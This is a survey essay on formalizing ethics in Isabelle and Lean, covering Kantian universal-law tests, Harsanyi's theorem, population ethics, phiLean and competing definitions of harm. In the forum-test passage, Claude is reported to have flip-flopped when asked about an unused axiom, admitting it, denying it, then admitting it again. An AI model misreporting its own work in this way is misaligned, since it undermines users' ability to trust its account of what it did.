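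Kantians disagree about what goes wrong in the imagined world. On one reading, the act becomes impossible, because the practice of promising would disappear. This reading has trouble with violence, since people could still kill each other if everyone did it. Christine Korsgaard argues instead that the maxim defeats its own purpose, because the false promise would no longer get the money. Likewise, if all mothers killed their crying children to sleep, a mother who did this could not count on living to enjoy the sleep, because her own mother might have killed her.

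Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, formalized Korsgaard's reading in Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, as in "When I am short of cash (C), I will make a false promise to repay a loan (A) to get some easy money (G)." A person wills a maxim if they perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal is achieved exactly when the person wills the maxim. It fails the universal-law test if it isn't effective in any world where everyone wills it, and Singh's axiom prohibits every maxim that fails the test. The theory takes about 100 lines on top of the existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic.

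### Lying, joking and the murderer at the door

Critics of Kant object that his theory forbids harmless jokes along with lies, because a joke can also be a false statement. Korsgaard replies that a lie works only if somebody believes it, while a joke only has to amuse. Singh reconstructs this reply with two factual premises. The first is a definition, on which the goal of a lie requires that someone believe a false statement and the goal of a joke doesn't. The second, which she calls the convention of trust, is that if everyone tells a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. So if everyone lied, lies would fail in their purpose, but jokes would not.

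A harder case is the murderer who knocks at your door and asks where his victim is. You know that she is in the house. It seems right to lie, but if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what people told them and search the house. Korsgaard points out that this murderer is hiding his plans. He thinks that you don't know he is a murderer, so he has no reason to suspect a lie, even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. (If he announced his plans, she thinks, you should refuse to answer.)

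Singh's version lists three factual premises for this case. The victim will be safe if the murderer believes she isn't home. People don't believe a statement they take to be a lie. And if everyone acts on a maxim, then people who think someone is in the relevant circumstances will expect that person to act on it.

The system reports that lying is prohibited and that joking and lying to the murderer are permissible. These are Korsgaard's answers, but the formal proofs don't follow her reasoning. The problem is the definition of a well-formed maxim. Singh found that her axiom led to contradictions when it covered maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She therefore limited it to maxims whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal, and defined these as follows, where s is the person acting:

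```
well_formed (C, A, G) s  ≡  ∀w. (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A s)) w
```

In any given world, C → G is false only if C is true and G is false. Under this definition, a maxim is therefore well-formed only if in *every* world the circumstances hold, the goal is not achieved and the person does not perform the act. So there is no world where everyone acts on a well-formed maxim. A maxim fails the test if it is ineffective in all worlds where everyone acts on it, which is automatically true if there are no such worlds. This is the same problem as with the definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. Every well-formed maxim fails the test and is prohibited, even "When I am hungry, I will eat to stop being hungry".

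The published proof about lying, for example, cites the assumption that the maxim is well formed, but never cites the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. The proof would still work if almost anything else replaced the lie.

The other two results are no better. The axiom prohibits all well-formed maxims, so a proof that one of them is permissible can succeed only if its assumptions contradict each other. In the murderer case, the proof cites only two assumptions, that the murderer's own maxim is well formed and that he is at the door. Neither is about lying to him. Singh notes in a code comment that the factual premises are unused, and concludes that they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

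The definition is easy to change. It should require only that the circumstances don't guarantee the act or the goal, that is, there is *some* world where C is true and G is false, and some world where C is true and the person does not perform the act. Someone would then have to redo the proofs, which would presumably need the factual premises after all. Korsgaard's arguments may well hold under the new definition, but Isabelle hasn't yet checked them.

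### Eight tests, and one that was missing

Besides relying on the kernel, Singh wrote eight tests, based on moral intuition and the literature on Kant, and applied them to three systems: Carmo and Jones's logic with nothing added, a version of an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy, and her own. Kroy proposed in 1976 that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone.

One test checks whether obligations hold for all people alike, and another checks whether they can conflict. Others check whether the system can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises, and acts that don't, such as killing. The plain logic passed none of the eight tests, Kroy's version passed two, and Singh's passed all eight.

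Testing a definition against known cases is a good method if some of the cases meet the definition and some don't, like 3 and 4 for "odd". Singh's tests check that the system can prohibit wrong acts but not that it permits an ordinary innocent one, so a system that prohibits everything can do very well on them. She also consulted the tests while writing her definitions, which made a perfect score more likely.

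Nitpick could not catch the mistake either. It found a model of Singh's axioms, which shows they are consistent, but a rule that prohibits every well-formed maxim can be consistent. The clue came from a different test, in which Singh used Nitpick to show that her axiom did not already follow from the plain logic. Nitpick returned a model with only one world, and a maxim whose circumstances held in that world but whose act and goal did not.

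### Which description of the act?

Even if someone repairs the definition and the proofs work, the universal-law test still faces its best-known objection, that its verdict depends on how one describes the maxim. Singh's example is a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If every John Doe did this, people would still trust everyone else, so the maxim passes. Kantians reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but then they need an account of which circumstances are relevant, and the formal theory doesn't contain one.

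The opposite mistake is also possible. If a man who wants to marry another man describes his maxim as "When I am a man, I will marry a man", it seems to fail the test, because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did this. Singh notes that Kantians would instead describe the maxim as "When I love a man, I will marry him". That version passes. Choosing it takes knowledge of why people marry, which somebody has to supply before entering the maxim into Isabelle.

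Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid the John Doe problem by leaving circumstances out of the maxim. In Olson's logic, called FULL, a maxim has only an act and a purpose. To test a maxim, Olson assumes that a person, Karli, wills both her maxim and a world where everyone with the same purpose acts the same way, then looks for a contradiction. Olson works through three cases on paper: a false promise to get travel money, the murder of a rival for a job, and a policy of never helping anyone. FULL prohibits all three. It would permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save her life, although the same cut made to kill a rival would be wrong.

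FULL also needs factual premises. For the false promise, Olson assumes that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise gets money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones. Taken literally, the last premise means that one false promise anywhere would destroy all trust in promises. Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional false promises and plans to add words such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

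The problem of description also arises in another form, because FULL might permit the murder if Karli describes it, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells. Olson concedes that ruling out such descriptions probably takes moral judgement.

Other objections to Kant concern the theory itself. Some critics think the consequences of an act matter in their own right, and others think a rule designed for a world of rational, well-behaved people gives poor guidance in ours. No proof from the Formula of Universal Law could answer these critics, because they reject the formula, which is an axiom of the formal theory. A proof can answer only narrower objections, such as the claim that the formula prohibits jokes.

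### Later use of the formal theories

Nobody seems to have built further formal work on either theory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller put their proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, where anyone can import it. The archive's page for the proof (*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2018) records one update in April 2019, which added the stronger version of the result, and lists no other entry that uses it.

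Later authors do cite these theories. Olson's paper describes FULL as an expansion of Singh's work, but it starts again with a new logic and doesn't import her code. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing the safety of advanced AI on Gewirth's principle because, they argue, a system's values may drift while its rationality can only improve. They treat the Isabelle proof as the foundation of the plan, and suggest that AI systems learn to make similar deductions in a closed environment where theorem provers are the only tools. They say much of this is still a research plan. The proof never uses the assumption that anyone is an agent, so it must be repaired before the plan can begin.

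The underlying logic has had more success. *Theory CJDDLplus*, the file on which the Gewirth proof depends, adapts the earlier version of Carmo and Jones's logic and adds Kaplan's perspectives. Singh also started from existing code for that logic, so she needed only 100 lines of her own. Reuse saves work here as it does with Mathlib, and it carries the same risk of inheriting errors. The Gewirth proof and Singh's project both inherited the flaw that Kjos-Hanssen had found.

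The theories don't share definitions, even where they discuss the same thing, which is one reason for the lack of reuse above that level. All three define acting for a purpose differently. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat it as a basic relation between a person and a purpose that leaves out the act. Singh's maxims add an act and circumstances, while Olson's include the act but not the circumstances. No theorem connects the three, so a result about agents in Gewirth's sense can't be applied directly to people who act on maxims in Kant's sense. Mathlib's reviewers would have asked somebody to choose a common definition, or at least to prove how the three are related.

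## Utility theory and population ethics: moral theorems that Mathlib can already support

The formal versions of Gewirth and Kant needed a logic of obligation. Some moral philosophy doesn't need one, because it already consists of axioms and theorems about which outcomes are better than others. The proofs use real numbers, sums and orderings, all of which Mathlib has.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

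In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a ranking of risky options must follow expected utility. A risky option, or prospect, gives each possible outcome some probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
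- Independence: if P is better than Q, then mixing the same chance of R into both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and some other gamble between them is worse than Q.

If a ranking obeys all four, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

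Suppose a week at the seaside is best for Ann, a week in the mountains is second best, and a week at home is worst. Let the seaside have utility 1 and home have utility 0. If the mountains are exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of the seaside and a 40% chance of home, their utility is 0.6. A coin flip between the mountains and home then has an expected utility of 0.3, so it is as good for her as a 30% chance of the seaside and a 70% chance of home.

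### Harsanyi's theorem with two people

The economist John Harsanyi used this theorem in 1955 to argue for utilitarianism. He assumed that the four axioms hold both for what is better for each person and for what is morally better overall. He linked the two with a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Ex-Ante Pareto. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the moral ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

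To see why, add Bob, whose best and worst weeks are the same as Ann's but whose utility for the mountains is 0.8. On the moral scale, let the outcome where both go to the seaside have value 1 and the outcome where both stay at home have value 0. Suppose also that sending only Ann to the seaside is exactly as good as sending only Bob.

1. Take two coin flips. The first sends both to the seaside or leaves both at home. The second sends only Ann or only Bob. Each person has a 50% chance of the seaside either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the flips are equally good. The first has a moral utility of 0.5. The second must have the same, so sending only Ann is worth 0.5, and so is sending only Bob.
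2. Now send Ann to the mountains and leave Bob at home. For Ann this is as good as a 60% chance of the seaside, and Bob stays at home in any case. So it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Sending only Bob to the mountains is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. Take two more flips. One sends both to the mountains or leaves both at home, and the other sends only Ann or only Bob to the mountains. Again they are equally good for each person. If x is the moral utility of sending both to the mountains, then 0.5x = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, so x = 0.7.

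Sending both to the mountains is therefore better than sending one of them to the seaside, which is worth 0.5. The moral utility of any outcome in this example is half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's.

The equal weights came from assuming that Ann's trip matters as much as Bob's. If sending only Ann to the seaside were worth 0.9 and sending only Bob were worth 0.1, sending both to the mountains would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. Sending only Ann to the seaside would then be better. Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values.

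Another worry, which the philosopher John Broome describes as the standard objection, is that the utilities may not measure well-being. Bob's 0.8 could mean that the mountains give him 80% of the benefit of the seaside, or that they give him half the benefit and a gamble is bad for him because of the risk. Harsanyi's theorem includes the 0.8 in its sum either way, but a classical utilitarian wants to add up the benefits.

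Danan, Gajdos and Tallon weaken the axioms in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* by dropping completeness, so two prospects can be unranked without being equally good. They get a set of weighted sums instead of one.

### Diamond's objection and the kidney lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's axioms give no weight to fair chances. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the point with two patients who need the same donated kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a doctor should hold a lottery rather than just give one of them the kidney.

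If the patients, Ann and Bob, each have utility 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, giving it to either one is worth 0.5. A fair lottery is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.5, so it is no better than giving the kidney to Ann, even though it gives Bob a chance. Diamond concluded that independence is wrong for moral rankings, even if it is right for individuals. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* turns the example into theorems showing that even very weak requirements of this kind conflict with the independence axiom.

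Broome replies that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. Losing a fair lottery is different from never having had a chance, and may be less bad. If losing the lottery has utility 0.1 instead of 0, the lottery gives one patient 1 and the other 0.1 whoever wins, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. This makes the lottery better without dropping any axiom.

This works for the kidney, but as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, it doesn't settle how to redescribe outcomes in general, or whether one can always do so without contradiction. The derivation above allowed any outcome to have any probability. If "Ann wins a fair lottery" is an outcome, there must then be a prospect in which Ann is certain to win a fair lottery, which is impossible.

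Bradley and Stefánsson explore a different answer, in which a half chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the kidney's value. If that chance is worth 0.6, the lottery scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Their answer keeps the sum but gives up expected utility for the individuals. They find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility can favour the lottery only under rather contrived assumptions, and that a theory in which chances are themselves goods does better.

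### Three populations

Harsanyi's theorem compares outcomes for the same people. Population ethics also compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Take three populations, where a life with welfare above 0 is worth living:

| Population | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 100, and 10 more at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
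| B | 20 people at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and no inequality. So by transitivity B is better than A. But many people think A is better than B, because everyone in A has an excellent life.

If we give up that last judgement, the same reasoning applies again. Adding 20 people at 10 to B and then levelling everyone to 45 gives 40 people at 45. Adding 40 more at 5 and levelling again gives 80 people at 26. Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, but which by this reasoning is better than A. Derek Parfit, who devised the example, named this the repugnant conclusion.

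The clash makes a short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem mere_addition {Population : Type} [Preorder Population]
    (A Aplus B : Population)
    (addition : A ≤ Aplus) (equality : Aplus < B) (quality : B < A) :
    False :=
  lt_irrefl A (addition.trans_lt (equality.trans quality))
```

Here `A ≤ Aplus` means that A+ is at least as good as A, and `Aplus < B` means that B is better than A+. `Preorder` is Mathlib's name for a transitive ranking in which everything is at least as good as itself. The whole proof is the last line, which chains the three premises to get `A < A`. This contradicts `lt_irrefl`, Mathlib's theorem that nothing is less than itself. The proof doesn't assume completeness, so allowing some populations to be incomparable would not remove the contradiction.

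A fuller version would derive the first two premises from general principles about welfare. Mathlib's multisets, collections in which a number may occur more than once, are a natural way to describe populations, and B would be `Multiset.replicate 20 70`. But Mathlib already uses ≤ between multisets to mean "is part of". Since A+ contains all of A, Lean could prove `A ≤ Aplus` without any moral premise. The author would need a new symbol for "at least as good as", and a careless reader might not notice if the author used ≤ instead.

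Each way out has defenders. Total utilitarians accept that B is better than A. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare denies that A+ is as good as A, but must then accept that adding one person with a miserable life at −10 to A is better than adding the ten people at 20, because the first lowers the average only to 90 and the second lowers it to 60. This is an example of what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

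Small changes to the axioms determine whether a theory can avoid both conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that no ranking can avoid both if it also meets four other conditions. One of these is a weakened form of the rule that adding someone with zero well-being makes no difference. A second theorem shows that, without that condition, a ranking can avoid both conclusions and still meet standard requirements such as treating everyone alike and favouring transfers from the better off to the worse off.

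Larry Temkin and others reject transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, tested this in Isabelle with Åqvist's logic. Sledgehammer derived a contradiction from the three judgements and transitivity. Nitpick found a model of the judgements without transitivity, and also found models for two weaker conditions. The paper recommends weakening transitivity as less drastic than dropping it.

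One of these weaker conditions keeps transitivity for "better than" but not for "at least as good as". For three single outcomes, as in the table, the judgements still conflict. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement. Nitpick could find a model only because the Isabelle version ranks possible worlds, and several worlds can contain the same population. The other condition forbids only cycles in which every step is strictly better, and it allows all three judgements. But A and A+ must then be equally good, although B is worse than A and better than A+.

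Harder theorems rely on less controversial premises. Arrhenius's *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000) shows that any theory based only on welfare implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions if it meets three reasonable conditions. A later version, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses weaker conditions. These theorems would be good candidates for formalization. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas calls the original proofs formidable and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth, which Arrhenius favours. The theorems also rely on the easily missed assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one.

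### The utility theorem in Lean

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A prospect, which Li calls a lottery, is a list of probabilities that add up to 1:

```
def Lottery (X : Type) [Fintype X] :=
  { p : X → Real // (∀ x, 0 ≤ p x) ∧ ∑ x, p x = 1 }
```

Mathlib supplies the real numbers, finite sums and finite types. Li had to define mixtures of lotteries, state the axioms and prove a series of lemmas. The most important is that if P is better than R and Q lies between them, exactly one mixture of P and R is as good as Q. That mixture gives an outcome its utility, as the 60% chance did for Ann's mountains.

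The continuity axiom printed in Li's paper is too strong, however, because it also applies when Q is exactly as good as P. Let P and Q both be the seaside and R be home. The axiom then requires some gamble between the seaside and home to be better than the seaside itself, but one of Li's lemmas proves that none is. So no ranking that satisfies the printed axioms can count anything as better than anything else. The existence theorem is then trivial, since giving every outcome utility 0 represents total indifference. The usual axiom avoids this by applying only when Q is strictly between P and R.

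The kernel would find no error here, because the axioms are consistent. A test on one ordinary example would have exposed the mistake. Li reports checking that rankings based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence, and a proof of continuity would have failed for Ann. The paper also claims to prove that certain AI systems learn rational preferences, but the printed code declares this as an axiom, which Lean's list of axioms would show immediately.

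### Wakker's theorem and a test that worked

Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) tackle a harder theorem by Peter Wakker in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*. The theorem concerns options with several parts, such as a job with a salary and a commute, and gives conditions under which the ranking of options matches the sum of a score for each part. If the parts are the lives of different people, the conclusion looks like Harsanyi's, but the argument doesn't need probabilities.

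Wakker's method builds a measuring rod from steps of equal value. Suppose that a pay rise from £30,000 to £33,000 exactly makes up for a commute lengthening from 30 minutes to 40, and that a rise from £33,000 to £37,000 does too. The two rises count as equal steps in value, even though the second is larger in pounds. Mathlib provided the topology, order theory, algebra and convex analysis, but the three researchers had to build the measuring rods, the comparisons between parts and a theorem that turns suitable orderings into continuous utility functions.

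One of the researchers' early statements was false. It was meant to help show that any two sums representing the same ranking differ only in their zeros and a common unit, but it fixed a pair of reference values and required their difference to equal every possible difference. If the reference values were 0 and 5, for instance, their difference would have to be 3 as well as 5. The researchers found the mistake when they tried the statement in a simple model with two real-valued parts, and they corrected it by letting the reference pair vary.

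Their main theorem assumes a cancellation rule: if a₁ + b₂ = b₁ + a₂ and b₁ + c₂ = c₁ + b₂, then a₁ + c₂ = c₁ + a₂. (In the actual rule, each equation is a judgement that two options are equally good.) The paper's English summary goes further than the proofs that Lean accepted. Its headline result is that this rule can't be derived from Wakker's other axioms, because a countermodel satisfies those axioms and breaks the rule. But that countermodel ranks options by a sum, and any sum obeys the rule, as one can see by adding the two equations and cancelling. The paper itself contains a lemma to that effect. The checked theorem about this model establishes only that it need not contain arbitrarily fine measuring rods. A different countermodel does break the rule, but the paper claims only that it satisfies a weaker independence axiom.

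### Asking Claude for new theorems

A forum post proposes that AI look for more moral theorems. Its author expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at subjects where people can measure success, but thinks proofs are an exception. As a quick test, they asked Claude for a new impossibility proof in each of three sessions.

The first proof showed that Arrhenius's theorem still applies under uncertainty about which moral theory is true. The author found this mildly interesting but obvious. The second concerned theories that give weight to both total welfare and the worst-off person's complaint, and its result followed directly from one of its definitions. The third, about five requirements for a well-behaved AI agent, was a special case of a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970.

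A commenter found more problems. The first proof introduced an axiom that it never used. Claude partly admitted this, then denied it, then admitted it again. Another supposed axiom required a theory to rank any two populations that "differ by at most some fixed bounded amount", and then listed a few examples. The commenter asked whether that condition was true of any two populations, and why an axiom included examples.

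Lean would have forced Claude to choose between readings such as these:

```
∃ k, ∀ P Q, distance P Q ≤ k → comparable P Q
∀ P Q, (∃ k, distance P Q ≤ k) → comparable P Q
```

The first fixes one bound k and requires comparisons only within it. In the second, the bound may depend on the pair, so the axiom covers every pair of finite populations and amounts to completeness. Claude would also have had to define the distance between two populations. One axiom was unused, and Mathlib has a linter that warns about those.

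The post's summary of Harsanyi's theorem also omitted the premise Diamond attacks, which is that the moral ranking must obey the four axioms. The commenter had to supply it.

Claude has since proved much harder theorems than these, so sloppy axioms may no longer be the main obstacle. Judging whether a theorem is interesting may be harder, though Claude did some of that too when it noticed, without being asked, that the second proof depended only on a definition and that the third theorem was a special case of a known result.

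### How much of ethics has this form

The commenter guessed that a tenth of papers in analytic philosophy contain a proof of some kind, which would be hundreds of papers a year. In ethics, the obvious candidates for a library built on Mathlib are theorems about risk, inequality, population size and how to combine different people's interests. Voting theory is a related field, and Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* proves in Lean that no voting system with three or more options can meet three basic conditions of fairness.

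All of this work requires someone to supply the numbers or rankings first. Nothing in Mathlib can determine whether a life's welfare is 20 or 100, whether welfare consists in pleasure or something else, or whether animals belong in the sum. These theorems are also of little use to a person who thinks it wrong to break a promise even when doing so would make the outcome better.

Where the theorems do apply, they show what people's axioms commit them to. Anyone who accepts the four axioms for moral rankings, for instance, has to explain away the appeal of the kidney lottery. But it is equally consistent with the proof to keep the lottery and reject independence, and philosophers choose between these responses by arguing about cases.

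These theorems have no shared library yet. In Li's 2025 paper a lottery is a list of probabilities, and in the 2026 paper with Tsetlin and Wang it is a nonempty list of prizes. Anyone using results from both would first have to prove how the two definitions are related.

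## phiLean and formal ontologies: shared definitions of moral concepts

*phiLean* is an attempt to build a shared library for all of philosophy. According to its GitHub page, the core library, philib, "aims to be for philosophy what mathlib is for mathematics". Its developers hope that writing arguments in Lean will expose ambiguous questions and turn unstated assumptions into explicit axioms. They also want people, and perhaps AI systems, to use the library to explore what different theories imply. The library was still tiny in January 2026, when a copy of the page showed 30 commits, or saved sets of changes.

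### The trolley problem and moral realism in phiLean

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless you pull a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. phiLean has a theorem called `pull_lever_is_obligatory`, filed under `UtilitarianAnalysis`. A utilitarian analysis needs very little code, as this sketch (not phiLean's own) shows:

```
inductive Action | pull | wait

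def deaths : Action → Nat
  | .pull => 1
  | .wait => 5

def obligatory (a : Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ b, b ≠ a → deaths a < deaths b
```

The formalization defines an action as `obligatory` if every other action leads to more deaths. Pulling the lever kills one person and waiting, the only alternative, kills five, so proving that pulling it is obligatory only requires showing that 1 is less than 5. The definition contains all the ethical content, and anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would reject it.

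Another entry, `realist_excluded_middle`, concerns moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are objectively true. It begins "for every realist theory and every moral judgement", and the rest presumably states that the judgement is either true or not true. Lean's standard axioms already imply this for any proposition. So if phiLean treated moral judgements as ordinary Lean propositions, the theorem would hold without realism, and anti-realists who think moral judgements are neither true nor false could not state their view. A separate type for moral judgements, with its own notion of truth, would avoid this, and the theorem does refer to a type called `MoralJudgment`.

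Both entries name the theory they depend on, which is sensible. The developers' hopes for Lean are less convincing. They suggest that a badly formed question will often produce a type error or a contradiction. Some will, but Lean would also accept this line:

```
axiom Harm : Action → Person → Prop
```

It introduces harm as an unexplained relation between actions and people. Philosophers could then prove theorems about harm without making the word any clearer.

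Apart from the aim, phiLean shares Mathlib's language and open invitation to contribute, and it imports Mathlib. phiLean's page lists no maintainers and no standards for accepting contributions. It suggests deontic logic as a future extension, although the trolley theorem already uses a predicate called `is_obligatory`. Lean's reply in a sample session on the page misspells the library's name, so somebody probably typed the reply by hand.

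Compared with Lean projects in other subjects, the phiLean of January 2026 was closer to a proposal than to a library. The Physlib community (2024) runs a Lean library for physics with seven named maintainers and, like Mathlib, asks for small contributions. *Linglib*, an experiment in using AI for linguistics, covers about 100 languages. If a linguist changes the definition of a verb's meaning, Lean shows which later theorems no longer follow.

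### What a formal ontology contains

Researchers can also fix shared meanings without a proof assistant, by writing a formal ontology. What follows uses an invented example and does not survey published ontologies. A small ontology of medical ethics might contain:

- Classes, such as person, action and treatment, with the information that every treatment is an action.
- Relations, such as "harms", between an action and a person, and "consents to", between a person and an action.
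- Definitions, such as "a harmful action is an action that harms at least one person".
- Rules, such as "harmful actions are forbidden", "treatments that the patient consents to are permitted" and "no action is both permitted and forbidden".

Suppose a surgeon amputates Omar's leg, with his consent, to save his life, and somebody records the amputation as harming him. A program called a reasoner can infer that the amputation is forbidden because it is harmful and permitted because Omar consented, and then report the contradiction. Because ontology languages are usually less expressive than Lean, the reasoner can find such conflicts without anyone writing a proof.

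The reasoner can't determine how to resolve the conflict. One option could be to add an exception to one of the rules. Another could be to deny that the amputation harmed Omar, since he would otherwise have died. Whether it harmed him depends on what "harms" means, and the ontology lists it as a relation without defining it.

### Worse off than what?

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses two common definitions. On the counterfactual definition, you are harmed if you are worse off than you would otherwise have been. On the temporal definition, which Rabenberg calls historical, you are harmed if you are worse off than you were before. In Lean they might look like this:

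```
structure Case where
  before : Int
  after : Int
  otherwise : Int

def counterfactualHarm (c : Case) : Prop := c.after < c.otherwise
def temporalHarm (c : Case) : Prop := c.after < c.before
```

A case consists of three numbers, which measure a person's welfare before an event, after it, and if it had not happened. The definitions usually agree. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, he is worse off than before and worse off than if she had not thrown it.

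The temporal and counterfactual definitions of harm give different results in a case called Slow Decline, from Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. A patient's disease is making him feel worse and worse. His doctor treats him, and he continues to decline, but more slowly. Say his welfare was 50 before the treatment and 40 afterwards, and would have been 20 without it. The temporal definition counts the treatment as a harm because he is worse off than before. The counterfactual definition doesn't, because he is better off than he would have been without it. Immerman thinks the treatment obviously benefits him.

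This looks like a good reason to adopt the counterfactual definition, but that definition has its own problem cases. In one that Immerman discusses, a man named Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil, in a rage. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and without that training he would have dismembered Phil. In another, which Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, takes from the literature, Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs but decides to keep them. Unruh also considers a doctor whose drug delays a patient's recovery. The numbers in this table are invented:

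| Case | Before | After | Otherwise | Counterfactual | Temporal | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment slows a decline | 50 | 40 | 20 | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Knight chokes Phil | 50 | 40 | 20 | no harm | harm | harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs | 50 | 50 | 60 | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Drug delays a recovery | 50 | 50 | 60 | harm | no harm | harm |

The treatment and the choking have the same three numbers but opposite intuitive verdicts. So do the golf clubs and the delayed recovery, if the illness is mild enough that the patient is as well off as Robin. A definition that uses only these three numbers therefore cannot match all four verdicts.

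Philosophers disagree about what to add. Immerman compares the person's welfare with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing to them. Phil would then have stayed at 50, so the choking is a harm. The patient in Slow Decline would have fallen to 20, so the treatment is not. But this comparison seems to imply that a neighbour who promises to water your plants and lets them die hasn't harmed you, because the neighbour did nothing.

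In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) keeps the temporal comparison but requires the event to cause the loss. The treatment therefore doesn't count as a harm, because the disease caused the decline. Immerman objects to this kind of view with a case in which I push you out of the way of a car and you skin your knee. The push causes you to be worse off than before, but it saves your life. Zhou's definition is about harm in some respect, so it can count the skinned knee as a harm and still allow that the push was good for you overall.

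Unruh separates suffering harm from being harmed by someone. The patient in Slow Decline suffers harm because he is getting worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harms him. *What it means to suffer harm* defends the temporal definition as an account of suffering harm, though it calls this the most unpopular account. The temporal definition has trouble with someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off, so Unruh adds a second way to suffer harm: being badly off, whatever came before. Being badly off can't be the whole definition. As Rabenberg points out, a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence has suffered harm without being badly off.

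An ontology with a single relation called "harms" would not capture these distinctions. To represent them, an ontology would need a class for harmed states, a relation between events and people, and a way to mark whether a harm is overall or only in some respect.

### When a library adopts one definition

If a library defines `Harm` temporally, and a user imports it and adds the rule that doctors may not harm their patients, Lean could prove that the doctor in Slow Decline must not give the treatment. If the library instead defines `Harm` counterfactually, and a user adds the rule that nobody may harm anyone, Lean could prove that Batman must not keep his own golf clubs. In both cases the user wrote only the rule, and the verdict depended on a definition they may never have read.

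The library's wording then settles a philosophical dispute. Anyone who rejects the verdict on Slow Decline would have to change the definition or use a different term. The two definitions of "odd" can be proved equivalent, but the two definitions of harm can't, because they disagree about Slow Decline.

### Leaving the baseline open

A library can instead leave the disputed part of the definition for its users to fill in. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, do this with a default level of welfare. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative and also below the default. Without the part about causation, the definition has this form:

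```
def Harms (d outcome alternative : Int) : Prop :=
  outcome < d ∧ outcome < alternative
```

Suppose a diner decides not to tip. The waiter's welfare is 0 without the tip and would have been 1 with it. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, d is plausibly 1, so the diner harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, d is 0 and the waiter's welfare is not below it, so the diner does no harm. A higher d can likewise make Batman's decision a harm, if Robin has been his caddy for years and has always received a new set of clubs.

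Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They think the definition should allow for disagreement, and they use it to find the source of disputes. In their main example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. The manufacturer says the only alternative was the worse crash. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both collisions. So they disagree about which alternatives belong in the model, as well as about Bob's driving.

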